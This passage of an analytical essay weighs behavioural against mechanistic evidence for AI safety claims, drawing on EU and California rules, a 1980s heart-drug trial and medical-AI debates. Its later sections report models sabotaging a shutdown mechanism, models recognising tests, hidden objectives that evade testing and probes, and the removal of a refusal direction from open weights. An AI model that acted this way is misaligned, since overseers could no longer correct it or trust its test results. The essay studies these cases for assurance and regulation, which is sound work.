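Trott considers the functional sense the minimum for saying that two models have the same mechanism. Matches in the other senses are optional, but each one increases our confidence that the mechanisms are alike.

His best candidate for a mechanism that many models share is the *induction head*. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. If the current token has occurred before, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and predicts that token. Earlier research had found induction heads in models of various sizes. They formed at similar points in training, worked with a head that attends to the previous token, and tended to be at similar relative depths. They therefore match across models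 in four of the five senses.

Trott then tested two of the senses, the developmental and the positional, on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia, a set of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, in four sizes of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs that differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. He examined the resulting 36 models at 16 checkpoints each, most of them from the first 1,000 training steps.

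He gave every model sentences from ten short stories and scored each head by the average share of attention that a token gives to the previous token. If the last four tokens of a five-token sentence give 90%, 80%, 100% and 70% of their attention to the previous token, the head scores 0.85. He then tracked the highest score in each model during training.

In all four model sizes, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared at around 1,000 training steps, after about two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest scores (R² = 0.95). In larger models, these heads appeared slightly earlier, and the highest scores rose more steeply and reached higher values.

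Position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Their positions in models of different sizes had little in common, apart from some tendency towards the middle layers. Trott explains that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to do the same job in two separately trained models.

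The 95% is a little less impressive than it sounds, because every model's score starts low and ends high, so any curve that rises at about the right time will account for much of the variation. More importantly, Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore did not test the functional sense, which he considers the most basic. He also deliberately chose an easy case, a simple component in small models with similar designs and the same training data. Attending to the previous token helps with almost any text, so training favours it in every model. A mechanism for refusing harmful requests depends on what a developer chose to train, and may vary much more.

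The results suggest that the engineers could predict when something will form in C better than where. They might be able to say that similar neurons will probably appear by a certain point in training, but they can't reuse an instruction such as "disable neurons 12 and 40 in layer 3". If the company instead updates B by training the existing weights a little further, the neurons keep their places. The engineers can then repeat the old experiment on the same neurons, although the extra training may have changed what they do.

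Trott argues that people would still need a theory to describe how circuits resemble each other and differ across models, even if automated tools soon find the circuits in every new model from scratch. These tools can also return different circuits for a single model when only the sample of prompts changes. A difference between the circuits found in B and C is therefore little evidence that the models differ unless it is larger than the differences between repeated searches of B with different prompt samples.

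### The EU's rule on similarly safe models

European regulators have had to decide how similar two models must be before a developer can rely on findings about one as evidence about the other. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, written by 13 independent experts, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models are mandatory. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

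The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, covers large-scale risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to one of these risks, the developer does not need to have independent evaluators test it for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the routine six-monthly updates to its safety report. The developer must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations and write the original report before release, justifying the comparison to the AI Office.

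A reference model must meet three conditions. It must have completed the Code's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must know enough about it, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. And there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three more:

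| Condition on the new model | Kind of likeness |
|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about | A judgement about possible harms, which may draw on any kind of evidence |
| It scores no higher than the reference model on "light-weight benchmarks" of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk | Behaviour |
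| There are "no known differences" in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds for concern | Mostly behaviour, with some design |

The rule therefore mainly requires the two models to behave alike. It also takes account of design, through the safeguards and the requirement that the developer know the reference model's architecture. No condition requires the two models to work in the same way internally. Evidence about mechanisms can still count as "other reasonable grounds". If researchers found that the new model had a mechanism for recognising tests and the reference model did not, the developer could hardly ignore the finding. Such evidence can therefore disqualify a model but is not required for a model to qualify, which is roughly the role that Pérez-González and Iranzo recommend.

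But the developer doesn't have to look for such evidence. The phrase "no known differences" resembles simple induction, in which knowing less makes it easier to extrapolate. The Code partly guards against this by requiring knowledge of the reference model and a safety margin for uncertainty. However, developers are presumed to know enough about any model they built, which is doubtful when so much of a network's structure emerges in training. The exemption also removes the outside evaluators who might have found a difference.

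Models A and B show how this could go wrong, although the Code would not cover a billing assistant. They gave identical answers to 1,000 questions, so B would pass a benchmark comparison with A. Only the third condition could reveal the problem, and only if someone at the company remembered that B's training data still contained the addresses and realised why that mattered.

The rule is easier to defend for risks such as chemical weapons than for loss of control. The benchmark condition requires a model to score no higher than the reference model. A model that is less capable in chemistry than one already on the market can probably give less help to somebody making a chemical weapon, whatever its internal mechanism. This argument doesn't work for loss of control, which also depends on a model's tendencies. A less capable model could be more likely to resist correction. Because the benchmark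 condition measures only capabilities, a difference in tendencies counts under the rule only if the developer already knows about it.

Because of this ceiling, developers also can't use the rule to carry a safety claim over to a substantially more capable model. A new flagship will usually outscore its predecessor and so need the full assessment, while smaller models and minor updates may qualify under the rule. Developers may also need to re-examine an earlier safety argument after an update. The Code lists further training, access to new tools and more computing power during use as changes that may undermine such an argument.

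A claim that rests on a comparison also depends on the reference model keeping its status. If the model loses that status, perhaps because somebody discovers a serious flaw in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. Several models may depend on the same reference, so one discovery could remove the justification for all of them.

The Code does not expressly address whether a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases might add up: if ten successive models each scored 2% higher than the one before, the tenth would score about 22% higher than the original reference model. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring every reference model released since July 2025 to have completed the full assessment with no exemptions.

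## Must a mechanism be known before something is called safe?

The EU's Code allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe" because it behaves like an older one, even if nobody knows how either works. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, and whether they should is an old dispute in medicine. A trial of heart drugs that began in 1987 has lessons for both sides.

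### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers and may cause no symptoms. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites a finding that patients with more than ten of these beats an hour died at four times the usual rate. Cardiologists reasoned that the extra beats could set off a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm (an arrhythmia), so a drug that suppressed them should save lives. Doctors prescribed such drugs widely, although earlier studies had failed to show this benefit. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that over 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide by April 1989.

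The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to test the reasoning. According to its summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour with mild symptoms or none, and had hearts that pumped less strongly than normal. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main stage, in which the researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that by the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had started trying the drugs, and 1,727 (75%) had responded and entered the main stage.

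In April 1989 an independent safety board examined the interim results, and the investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. Echt and colleagues later published the full figures for the 1,498 patients assigned to one of these two drugs or its placebo, whom they had followed for an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | On a drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
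| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

8.3% of the patients on a drug died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. If the drugs had no effect on deaths from arrhythmia, chance would produce a gap this large only about four times in 10,000.

The researchers could not have detected the danger from milder problems, because the two groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or non-fatal arrhythmias brought on by treatment. The interim figures for a third drug, moricizine, showed no significant excess of deaths, so the researchers kept testing it. They later stopped that part of the trial early too, because more patients were dying on moricizine than on placebo.

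### What the mechanism left out

The cardiologists reasoned that the drug suppresses extra beats and that having fewer extra beats prevents deaths. The first claim was correct, and the researchers had confirmed it in every patient before assigning treatments. The second rested mainly on a correlation between extra beats and death. The extra beats might have been like Woodward's barometer, a by-product of the heart damage that caused the deaths. Maloney notes that another class of drugs, beta blockers, did improve survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

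The reasoning also left out the drugs' other effects. Maloney explains that such a drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal arrhythmia, or make a lethal arrhythmia more likely when the heart is short of blood. The trial measured only the net effect, about five additional deaths per 100 patients. Perhaps suppressing the beats prevented one death per 100 while the other effects caused six, or suppression prevented none and the other effects caused five. Echt and colleagues concluded that the mechanisms behind the extra deaths were unknown.

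A partial account of a mechanism can be true and still lead to a wrong conclusion about safety. Suppose the energy company's engineers find an activation that is high whenever model B is about to disclose an address, and retrain B until the activation stays low. They have confirmed only that retraining lowers the activation. To find out whether it also protects customers, they have to count how often the retrained model discloses addresses.

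But statistical evidence can also fail to reveal a danger, just as mechanistic reasoning can. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), a journal article on the results, reports that the manufacturers already had records of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs, and those records showed no sign of this danger. The trial found it with about 750 patients on the drugs. Many people with heart disease die whatever they take, so extra deaths are hard to notice without a comparable group on placebo.

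### The Russo-Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that medicine needs both kinds of evidence. Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, discusses the current version, by Yafeng Shan and Williamson. To establish that A causes B, one normally has to establish that:

1. A and B are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that might influence both.
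2. Some mechanism, or set of mechanisms, leads from A to B and can account for the size of the correlation.

The main argument for the second condition is that correlations can also arise from chance, biased samples or a common cause, and evidence of a mechanism helps to rule these out. The current wording covers a set of mechanisms because other mechanisms may cancel the effect of one that leads from A to B, as probably happened with the heart drugs.

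Before the trial, the claim that these drugs save lives met neither condition. Doctors had found a correlation between extra beats and death, but none between taking the drugs and surviving, and nobody had ruled out counteracting mechanisms. After the trial, researchers accepted that the drugs killed people, though they did not know how. This looks like a counterexample to the thesis, but defenders can reply that the thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not a description of it. Shan and Williamson accept that a single study can support both conditions, and a well-run randomised trial is strong evidence that something connects the drug to the deaths.

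### Smoking and lung cancer

Smoking is a harder case, because nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for decades. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether something else, such as an inherited trait, might make people both smoke and develop lung cancer. It concluded that smoking itself was a cause, and it recommended public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that the causal link was certainly established by 1976, when Richard Doll and Richard Peto published 20 years of observations of British doctors. Researchers still had only a plausible mechanism, based on knowing that smoke carries many chemicals into the lungs and that some chemicals cause tumours, and they had not confirmed it.

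Gillies therefore weakens the thesis so that the mechanism need only be plausible, meaning that it has support from general background knowledge and is not just a good story. Wilde objects that this is too weak. Russo and Williamson hold that a causal claim can explain a patient's illness because it implies that a real mechanism produced the illness. If so, anyone who has established the claim has also established that there is a mechanism.

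Wilde answers by distinguishing what we need to reach a causal conclusion from what follows from it. To conclude that smoking causes cancer, we need a strong correlation and a plausible mechanism. Once we know that smoking causes cancer, we also know that some mechanism connects them, just as someone who knows that a letter has arrived knows that somebody delivered it, without having seen who. Critics may ask where the additional evidence for the mechanism comes from. Wilde replies that whatever follows from something we know is also established, but offers this as one possible response, not as a proof.

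This seems right about smoking, but it helps less with safety claims. The energy company can't tell from knowing that *some* mechanism exists whether model B will still complete rows when tabs replace the commas. The thesis is also about showing that one thing causes another, whereas a safety claim is usually that a system will *not* cause a harm, or will do so only rarely. A plausible account of how a system behaves well supports such a claim only weakly, because the harm may come about in some other way, as it did with the heart drugs, which suppressed extra beats just as their makers said.

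### London's defence of opaque systems

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors may use an AI system nobody understands, provided that researchers have carefully tested its accuracy on the task in question. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When we know little about the causes at work in a field, tested results are a better guide than theories about why something works.
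2. Medicine is such a field. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.
3. Many medical theories have been harmful as well as incomplete. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.
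4. A less accurate system misses more illness. So unless its simplicity brings patients some other benefit, preferring it costs lives.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

London argues that even an accurate system should be approved only for specific uses, as a drug is, and that researchers should test each use separately. In one of his examples, a neural network predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, and it rated those with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. The records it learned from showed this pattern because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The network's developers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about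 who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for deciding who needs that care.

That is a good rule, but people can follow it only if they notice that a use is new. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would change the practice that made its predictions true. The hospital could not detect this from the network's accuracy score, but a doctor who saw how asthma affected the predictions might.

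### Replies to London

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs defeats the case for banning opaque systems, but they deny that accuracy guarantees better health. Patients benefit only if doctors act on a system's output, and experts are more inclined to ignore a system they find opaque, even when it is usually right. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as test results.

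Trials of medical AI can also repeat the mistake made with the heart drugs by measuring an intermediate result instead of patients' health. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) describes trials of a system that helps doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors using it found more small growths, but specialists disagree about whether finding these does much to prevent cancer, and treating them can do harm. This is an objection to poor outcome measures, not to opacity, and London also wants trials that measure what matters to patients. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* (Ratti and Zuchowski) describes such a trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to have their breast scans read either by two doctors or by one doctor with an AI system. The first results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for the doctors.

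Genin and Grote add that researchers should also find out how a system improves care, and they cite Russo and Williamson in support. They mean the mechanism in the hospital rather than in the network, namely whether doctors changed their diagnoses, which doctors did, and what treatment followed. In one study they cite, of skin cancer diagnosis, less experienced doctors benefited considerably from AI advice. Experienced doctors gained little, and the advice tended to mislead them when they gave up a diagnosis they had been confident about. An average over both groups would not predict the effect in a clinic staffed only by specialists.

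Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that hospitals can demand that a system be both tested and understood, rather than choose between them. They point out that medicine already requires specialists to operate X-ray machines, because the people in charge need to know how a complex device can fail. Trials are also slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on patients. But medical theories are often wrong, so this screening could also discard models that work.

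The most serious difficulty for London is that a model's accuracy can fall after testing. Ratti and Zuchowski imagine a model that learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as a lost sense of smell. When the virus mutates and that symptom becomes rarer, the model gets worse. Doctors can foresee this only if they know that the model relies on the symptom. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a related objection that researchers often expect a drug's measured effect to carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, but a model may fail at another hospital in the same city.

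Ratti and Zuchowski nevertheless defend a version of London's comparison. They argue that a drug trial tests a molecule together with a dose, a schedule and a type of patient, and shows where the benefit ends. They want developers to report the same sort of limits for AI, including who may use a system, on what equipment and with what data. Reporting these limits makes it easier to see when a measured accuracy no longer applies. However, the conditions recorded during testing will include the prevalence of a lost sense of smell only if somebody suspected it mattered.

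### How an AI model differs from a drug

Flecainide acts the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial, but people may not. Genin and Grote worry that doctors may try harder because researchers are comparing them with a machine. If the doctors don't know which group they are in, the extra effort is spread over both groups and the comparison stays fair, but the trial still doesn't show how they will work when nobody is watching. The problem is worse with a language model, because the model itself may recognise the test, and random assignment cannot correct for that. This weakens behavioural evidence and makes evidence from inside the model more valuable, provided that it can show whether recognising a test changes what the model does.

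Aspirin's long record is reassuring because aspirin has remained the same molecule. Few AI models stay in use long enough to build such a record, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* notes that even the order of the training data can affect the resulting model. This turnover weakens statistical evidence about rare harms. But it gives mechanistic evidence little advantage, because an account of one model's neurons may not fit the next model, just as a finding about aflatoxin in mice did not hold for rats. For common harms, behavioural tests have the advantage because a developer can repeat them on each new model in a few hours.

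Tests on a model are also safer than tests on patients. The heart trial took about two years to reveal the danger, and 37 more people died on the drugs than on placebo. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, while patients differ from one another. These differences favour statistical evidence, but only for claims about what the model outputs. Claims about what happens to people who use the model require the developer to study people, which takes as long as it does for a drug.

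Engineers can change any part of a network, and of the differences from medicine, this one most favours mechanistic evidence. The cardiologists could not block flecainide's other effects and leave only the suppression of extra beats, so they never learned which of the two explanations was right. The company's engineers could test two such explanations separately by disabling one pathway at a time. London's argument relies on how hard it is to check theories of mechanism in medicine, so it is somewhat weaker where checking is this easy. But disabling a pathway may have side effects, as the heart drugs did, so the engineers need to look for new harms as well as the one they meant to prevent.

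## Which safety claims can each kind support?

The dispute over medical AI is mostly about the claim that a system is accurate enough to use. Developers of language models may also claim that a model can do something, that it can't, that it rarely causes harm, that attackers can't misuse it, or that it isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Knowledge of mechanisms matters much more for some of these claims than for others.

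### A capability is present or absent

"Model B can reproduce a customer's address" is true if at least one input makes B do so. The energy company can establish this by giving B the beginning of a database row and checking its answer against the records. The company should repeat the test to rule out a lucky guess, but it doesn't need to know how B produces the address. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) rates behavioural evidence as sufficient for showing that a capability is present. Internal evidence would be weaker on its own, because a probe can read information that the model never uses.

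"Model B cannot reproduce an address" is true only if every input fails to produce one. A single success refutes the claim, but each failure rules out only the input tested, so no practical number of failures can prove it. For example, if one prompt style in 50 brings out a dangerous skill, someone who tries 20 styles at random has a 67% chance of missing it (0.98²⁰). It is therefore easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one.

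Testers can reduce this difficulty through elicitation, which means trying harder to bring out what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, to minimise both missed capabilities and deception by the model during the test. The methods must also match what people who might misuse the model could do. Examples include giving the model more computing time, tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). Fine-tuning is especially informative because a model that still fails after training on the task probably lacks the skill rather than withholding it.

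Developers can also argue that a harmful task requires some step the model can't perform, even with help. This argument relies on how the task works, not how the network works, and it fails if there is a way around the step. Knowledge of the network best supports claims about what a model can't do when they concern stored facts. A model can't have stored an address that was never in its training data, but it may be able to build a skill from other skills that nobody thought to remove.

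For most dangerous capabilities, then, the evidence that a model lacks them is behavioural. It depends on the assumption that testers were at least as good at eliciting the capability as anyone will be after release. A new prompting technique can make that assumption false even if the model hasn't changed.

### A harm stays below a rate in ordinary use

A claim that a harm occurs below a stated rate rests mainly on statistical generalisations. To establish it, a developer needs enough conversations, drawn at random from the same kind of use, and a reliable way to recognise the harm. One harmful conversation doesn't refute the claim, but a rate clearly above the stated limit does. If the developer promised fewer than one disclosure per million conversations and then found 12 in two million, the promise would be very hard to defend. If the true rate were one in a million, 12 or more disclosures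 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 700,000 samples of that size.

How researchers identify a harm can greatly change its measured rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, examined studies of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. When they scored the same answers in several ways, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which language model judged the answers and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. A claim about a harm rate should therefore specify the judge as well as the conditions of use.

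A rate also doesn't show what caused it. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unusual statements of taste in art and design, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. So a similar rate after training on harmful examples would not show that the harmful content caused the misalignment.

### A model resists determined attackers

A claim about attackers concerns the worst input they can find, however rare that input is in ordinary use. A single attack refutes the claim if it works repeatedly and requires only the skill and resources covered by the claim. Strictly, only a proof covering every input would establish the claim, and researchers have proofs only for tiny networks or for slight changes to particular inputs.

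Developers can make a more limited claim by treating each team of attackers as one trial. If ten independent teams of similar skill all fail, the 95% upper bound on the next team's chance of success is still 26%. After release, thousands of people may try, and one who succeeds can publish the method. KataGo's defences held against the attackers they were trained on but failed against new ones.

Mechanistic knowledge supports safety claims about attacks more strongly, because it can rule out a whole class of attacks at once, such as attempts to extract addresses that model A never had. This knowledge is often about the system around the network, such as which files the network can open, and engineers understand that system much better than the network itself.

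Knowing a mechanism can also refute a claim of resistance. Gupta and colleagues describe how Arditi and others found a single direction in the activations of several open models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Removing it stopped the models from refusing and barely changed their general abilities. Anyone who can download such a model's weights can do the same, so its record of refusing harmful requests is weak evidence of what that person could make it do.

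### A model has, or lacks, a hidden objective

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues in at least some circumstances and conceals from its developers. Even showing that a model has one is harder than showing that it has a capability, because the same behaviour can have several explanations. In one experiment that Gupta and colleagues discuss, some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but a later investigation found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

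To prevent such overinterpretation, Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. The table applies them to a model that gives users false information:

| Level | What the evidence shows | Example | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How often the model does something, in a stated setting and according to a stated judge | The model gives false answers in 5% of test conversations | Monitoring, further research, telling the public |
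| Functional | The behaviour reliably has an effect that matters for safety | People who read the answers come to believe them | Restrictions on use, regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | What produces the behaviour | The model gives false answers because training rewarded them, and changing the reward stops it | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

Researchers can work through these levels in any order. They can also find causal evidence without looking inside the network, because the cause may be a training signal or a feature of the prompt. For example, they could gather evidence that a model has an objective by changing what it stands to gain and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly across many situations.

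Gupta and colleagues answer the objection that waiting for strong evidence is reckless when the possible harm is enormous. They agree that behavioural evidence can justify precautions, but insist that researchers shouldn't describe uncertain findings as settled. A developer may therefore have good reason to delay a release because of a suspicious test result, even if passing the same test would not have shown that the model was safe.

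### Can two models leave the same record?

Seth and Sankarapu, who both work at Lexsi Labs, argue that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model that hides its objective throughout testing produces the same behavioural record as a model that never had one.
2. Evidence that would be the same in both cases cannot distinguish them.
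3. Therefore, no behavioural record from testing can verify that the objective is absent.

This is a worse form of the problem with models A and B, because no pasted row will expose a model that recognises every test.

The argument is sound if "verify" means ruling out a hidden objective completely. Clean tests still give some evidence against one, because not every model with a hidden objective would conceal it perfectly. Suppose that of 1,000 models, 900 have no hidden objective, 50 have one and hide it badly, and 50 have one and hide it perfectly. Before testing, 10% have a hidden objective. Thorough testing exposes the 50 that hide it badly, so 50 of the 950 models that pass still have one, which is 5.3%. A clean record therefore roughly halves the risk, but further tests of the same kind will never lower it below 5.3%.

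These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that the value of a clean record depends on what share of models with hidden objectives could conceal them perfectly. Among models too weak to recognise a test, that share should be small, so clean test results are fairly reassuring. This is harder to assume for recent models, since GPT-5.2 identified almost every artificial test when asked.

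Seth and Sankarapu in effect accept that behavioural tests could provide evidence. They would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models, which would be impossible if hidden objectives never showed up in test results.

Their argument also applies to internal evidence. A model might represent its objective in a form that a particular probe can't detect, and so produce the same probe readings as a harmless model. But a probe may catch models that behavioural tests miss. Suppose a probe flags 40 of the 50 perfect concealers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless models. If we set aside every flagged model, 820 remain, of which ten (1.2%) have a hidden objective. Real probes may distinguish the two groups less well. Gupta and colleagues found that two deception probes often flagged honest sarcasm, or a model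 reciting a deceptive line as an actor would.

Finally, the argument applies only to behaviour observed in testing. A hidden objective that causes harm in use must eventually affect the model's behaviour, so monitoring after release may reveal it, provided the early signs are visible and the first harmful act isn't a catastrophe.

### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if it meets at least one of two conditions:

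- an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions;
- the structure of the evidence does not support the step from the evidence to the claim.

A fragile claim may still be true. The claim "Our model has no hidden objective, because it passed our tests" is fragile on the second condition even if anyone can repeat the tests. The definition is useful because it separates poor access from poor inference, and letting outsiders rerun the tests fixes only poor access.

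A law or guideline has an *audit gap* if the evidence it accepts assumes more access to a model than independent evaluators can usually get. Seth and Sankarapu make this comparison for each law or guideline using five levels of access: querying the model, reading documents about it, seeing some of its internals, having full access to its weights and training data, and inspecting it under a state's authority.

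They applied this to 21 documents: 17 laws, guidelines and other instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and four others for comparison, such as AI companies' voluntary frameworks. They rated three red, meaning that evaluators don't have the necessary access, and 16 amber, meaning that special arrangements could provide it. They rated Singapore's testing framework partly green because most of its claims are about things tests can measure, such as bias and robustness. They left a United Nations resolution unrated.

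The ratings are less reliable than the colours suggest. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text and that the ratings involve judgements about what evaluators should be able to obtain. Their treatment of California's law is also inconsistent. They write that the law accepts behavioural tests and documents as evidence, which evaluators can largely get already, so by their own definition the gap should be small or absent. They rate it red because they think the law also requires claims about hidden objectives that such evidence can't support.

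Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". They propose a voluntary trial in which outside evaluators would reproduce three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The three might support each other where any one alone would mislead. The trial would cover only claims that evaluators can check on a set of examples, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Success would strengthen a claim about refusal but would not show that the model has no hidden objective. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

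### What California and the EU require as evidence

California's *SB 53* (2025) doesn't require evidence that hidden objectives are absent, although Seth and Sankarapu write that governance instruments increasingly do. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act doesn't specify whether the evidence should be behavioural or internal.

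The Act requires developers to tell the state within 15 days of discovering that a model has used deceptive techniques to subvert their controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They do not have to report deception in a test designed to provoke it. The Act does not require developers to prove that there is no deception.

The Act does restrict what developers may claim publicly on weak evidence. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company could arguably break this rule by announcing that its tests *proved* a model had no dangerous hidden objective.

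SB 53 has civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can seek. Seth and Sankarapu also write, incorrectly, that it dropped the civil penalties of SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Seth and Sankarapu are right that the Act requires no outside audit. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but those would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, not whether their models were safe.

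*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Under it, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check what they report. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues add that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and the Act gives the state no express right to test one.

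The EU's AI Act is more specific about methods. Article 55(1)(a) requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 55(1)(b) requires them to assess and mitigate possible large-scale risks. Annex XI requires their documentation to describe the evaluation strategies and results, and the method for identifying limitations. None of these provisions requires proof that a model has no hidden objective.

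Evaluation is mostly behavioural today, but if methods for inspecting networks' internals became reliable and standard, the phrase "state of the art" could require developers to use them. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* adds that signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out a risk with something simpler. This demanding standard governs when a developer may use a less advanced method, not when a model counts as safe.

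In an appendix, Seth and Sankarapu grant that the audit gap may be partly deliberate, because regulators often require a well-documented process where complete verification is impossible. The legal texts support this reading. Their technical point still holds, because a developer can comply fully with SB 53 or Article 55 without knowing whether its model has a hidden objective, so compliance does not prove that the model has none.

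### A safety case for the billing assistant

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but for systems with stable designs and known ways of failing. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. They break the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. The arguments explain why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those together support the main one. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI, including test results, mechanistic evidence, formal methods and data from actual use, and expect most cases to combine several.

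Suppose the energy company chooses model A, whose training data contained no addresses, and gives it a tool that fetches the signed-in customer's file. The main claim is that this assistant will disclose another customer's address in fewer than one conversation in a million, and that nobody can use it to find the address of a customer they choose.

The argument is that an address can reach the model's reply from only three places: the weights, the tool, or text in the conversation. An address that the user typed is not a disclosure. But the customer's own file may contain staff notes that mention somebody else's address, such as a neighbour's. The company therefore needs four sub-claims:

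| Sub-claim | Type of claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights hold no customer's address | Capability absent | A search of all the training data, and attempts to extract addresses with the tool switched off | One true address that nobody supplied | Mechanistic |
| The tool returns only the signed-in customer's file, whatever the model requests | Resistance to attackers | A review or proof of the tool's code, and attempts to fetch other files | One file belonging to somebody else | Mechanistic |
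| Staff notes lead to a disclosure in fewer than one conversation in a million | Rate in ordinary use | About three million random conversations with no disclosure | Clearly more disclosures than the rate allows | Statistical |
| The program that checks those conversations recognises disclosures | Capability present, with a known error rate | Transcripts in which the company has planted addresses, and a count of how many the program finds | Frequent misses | Statistical |

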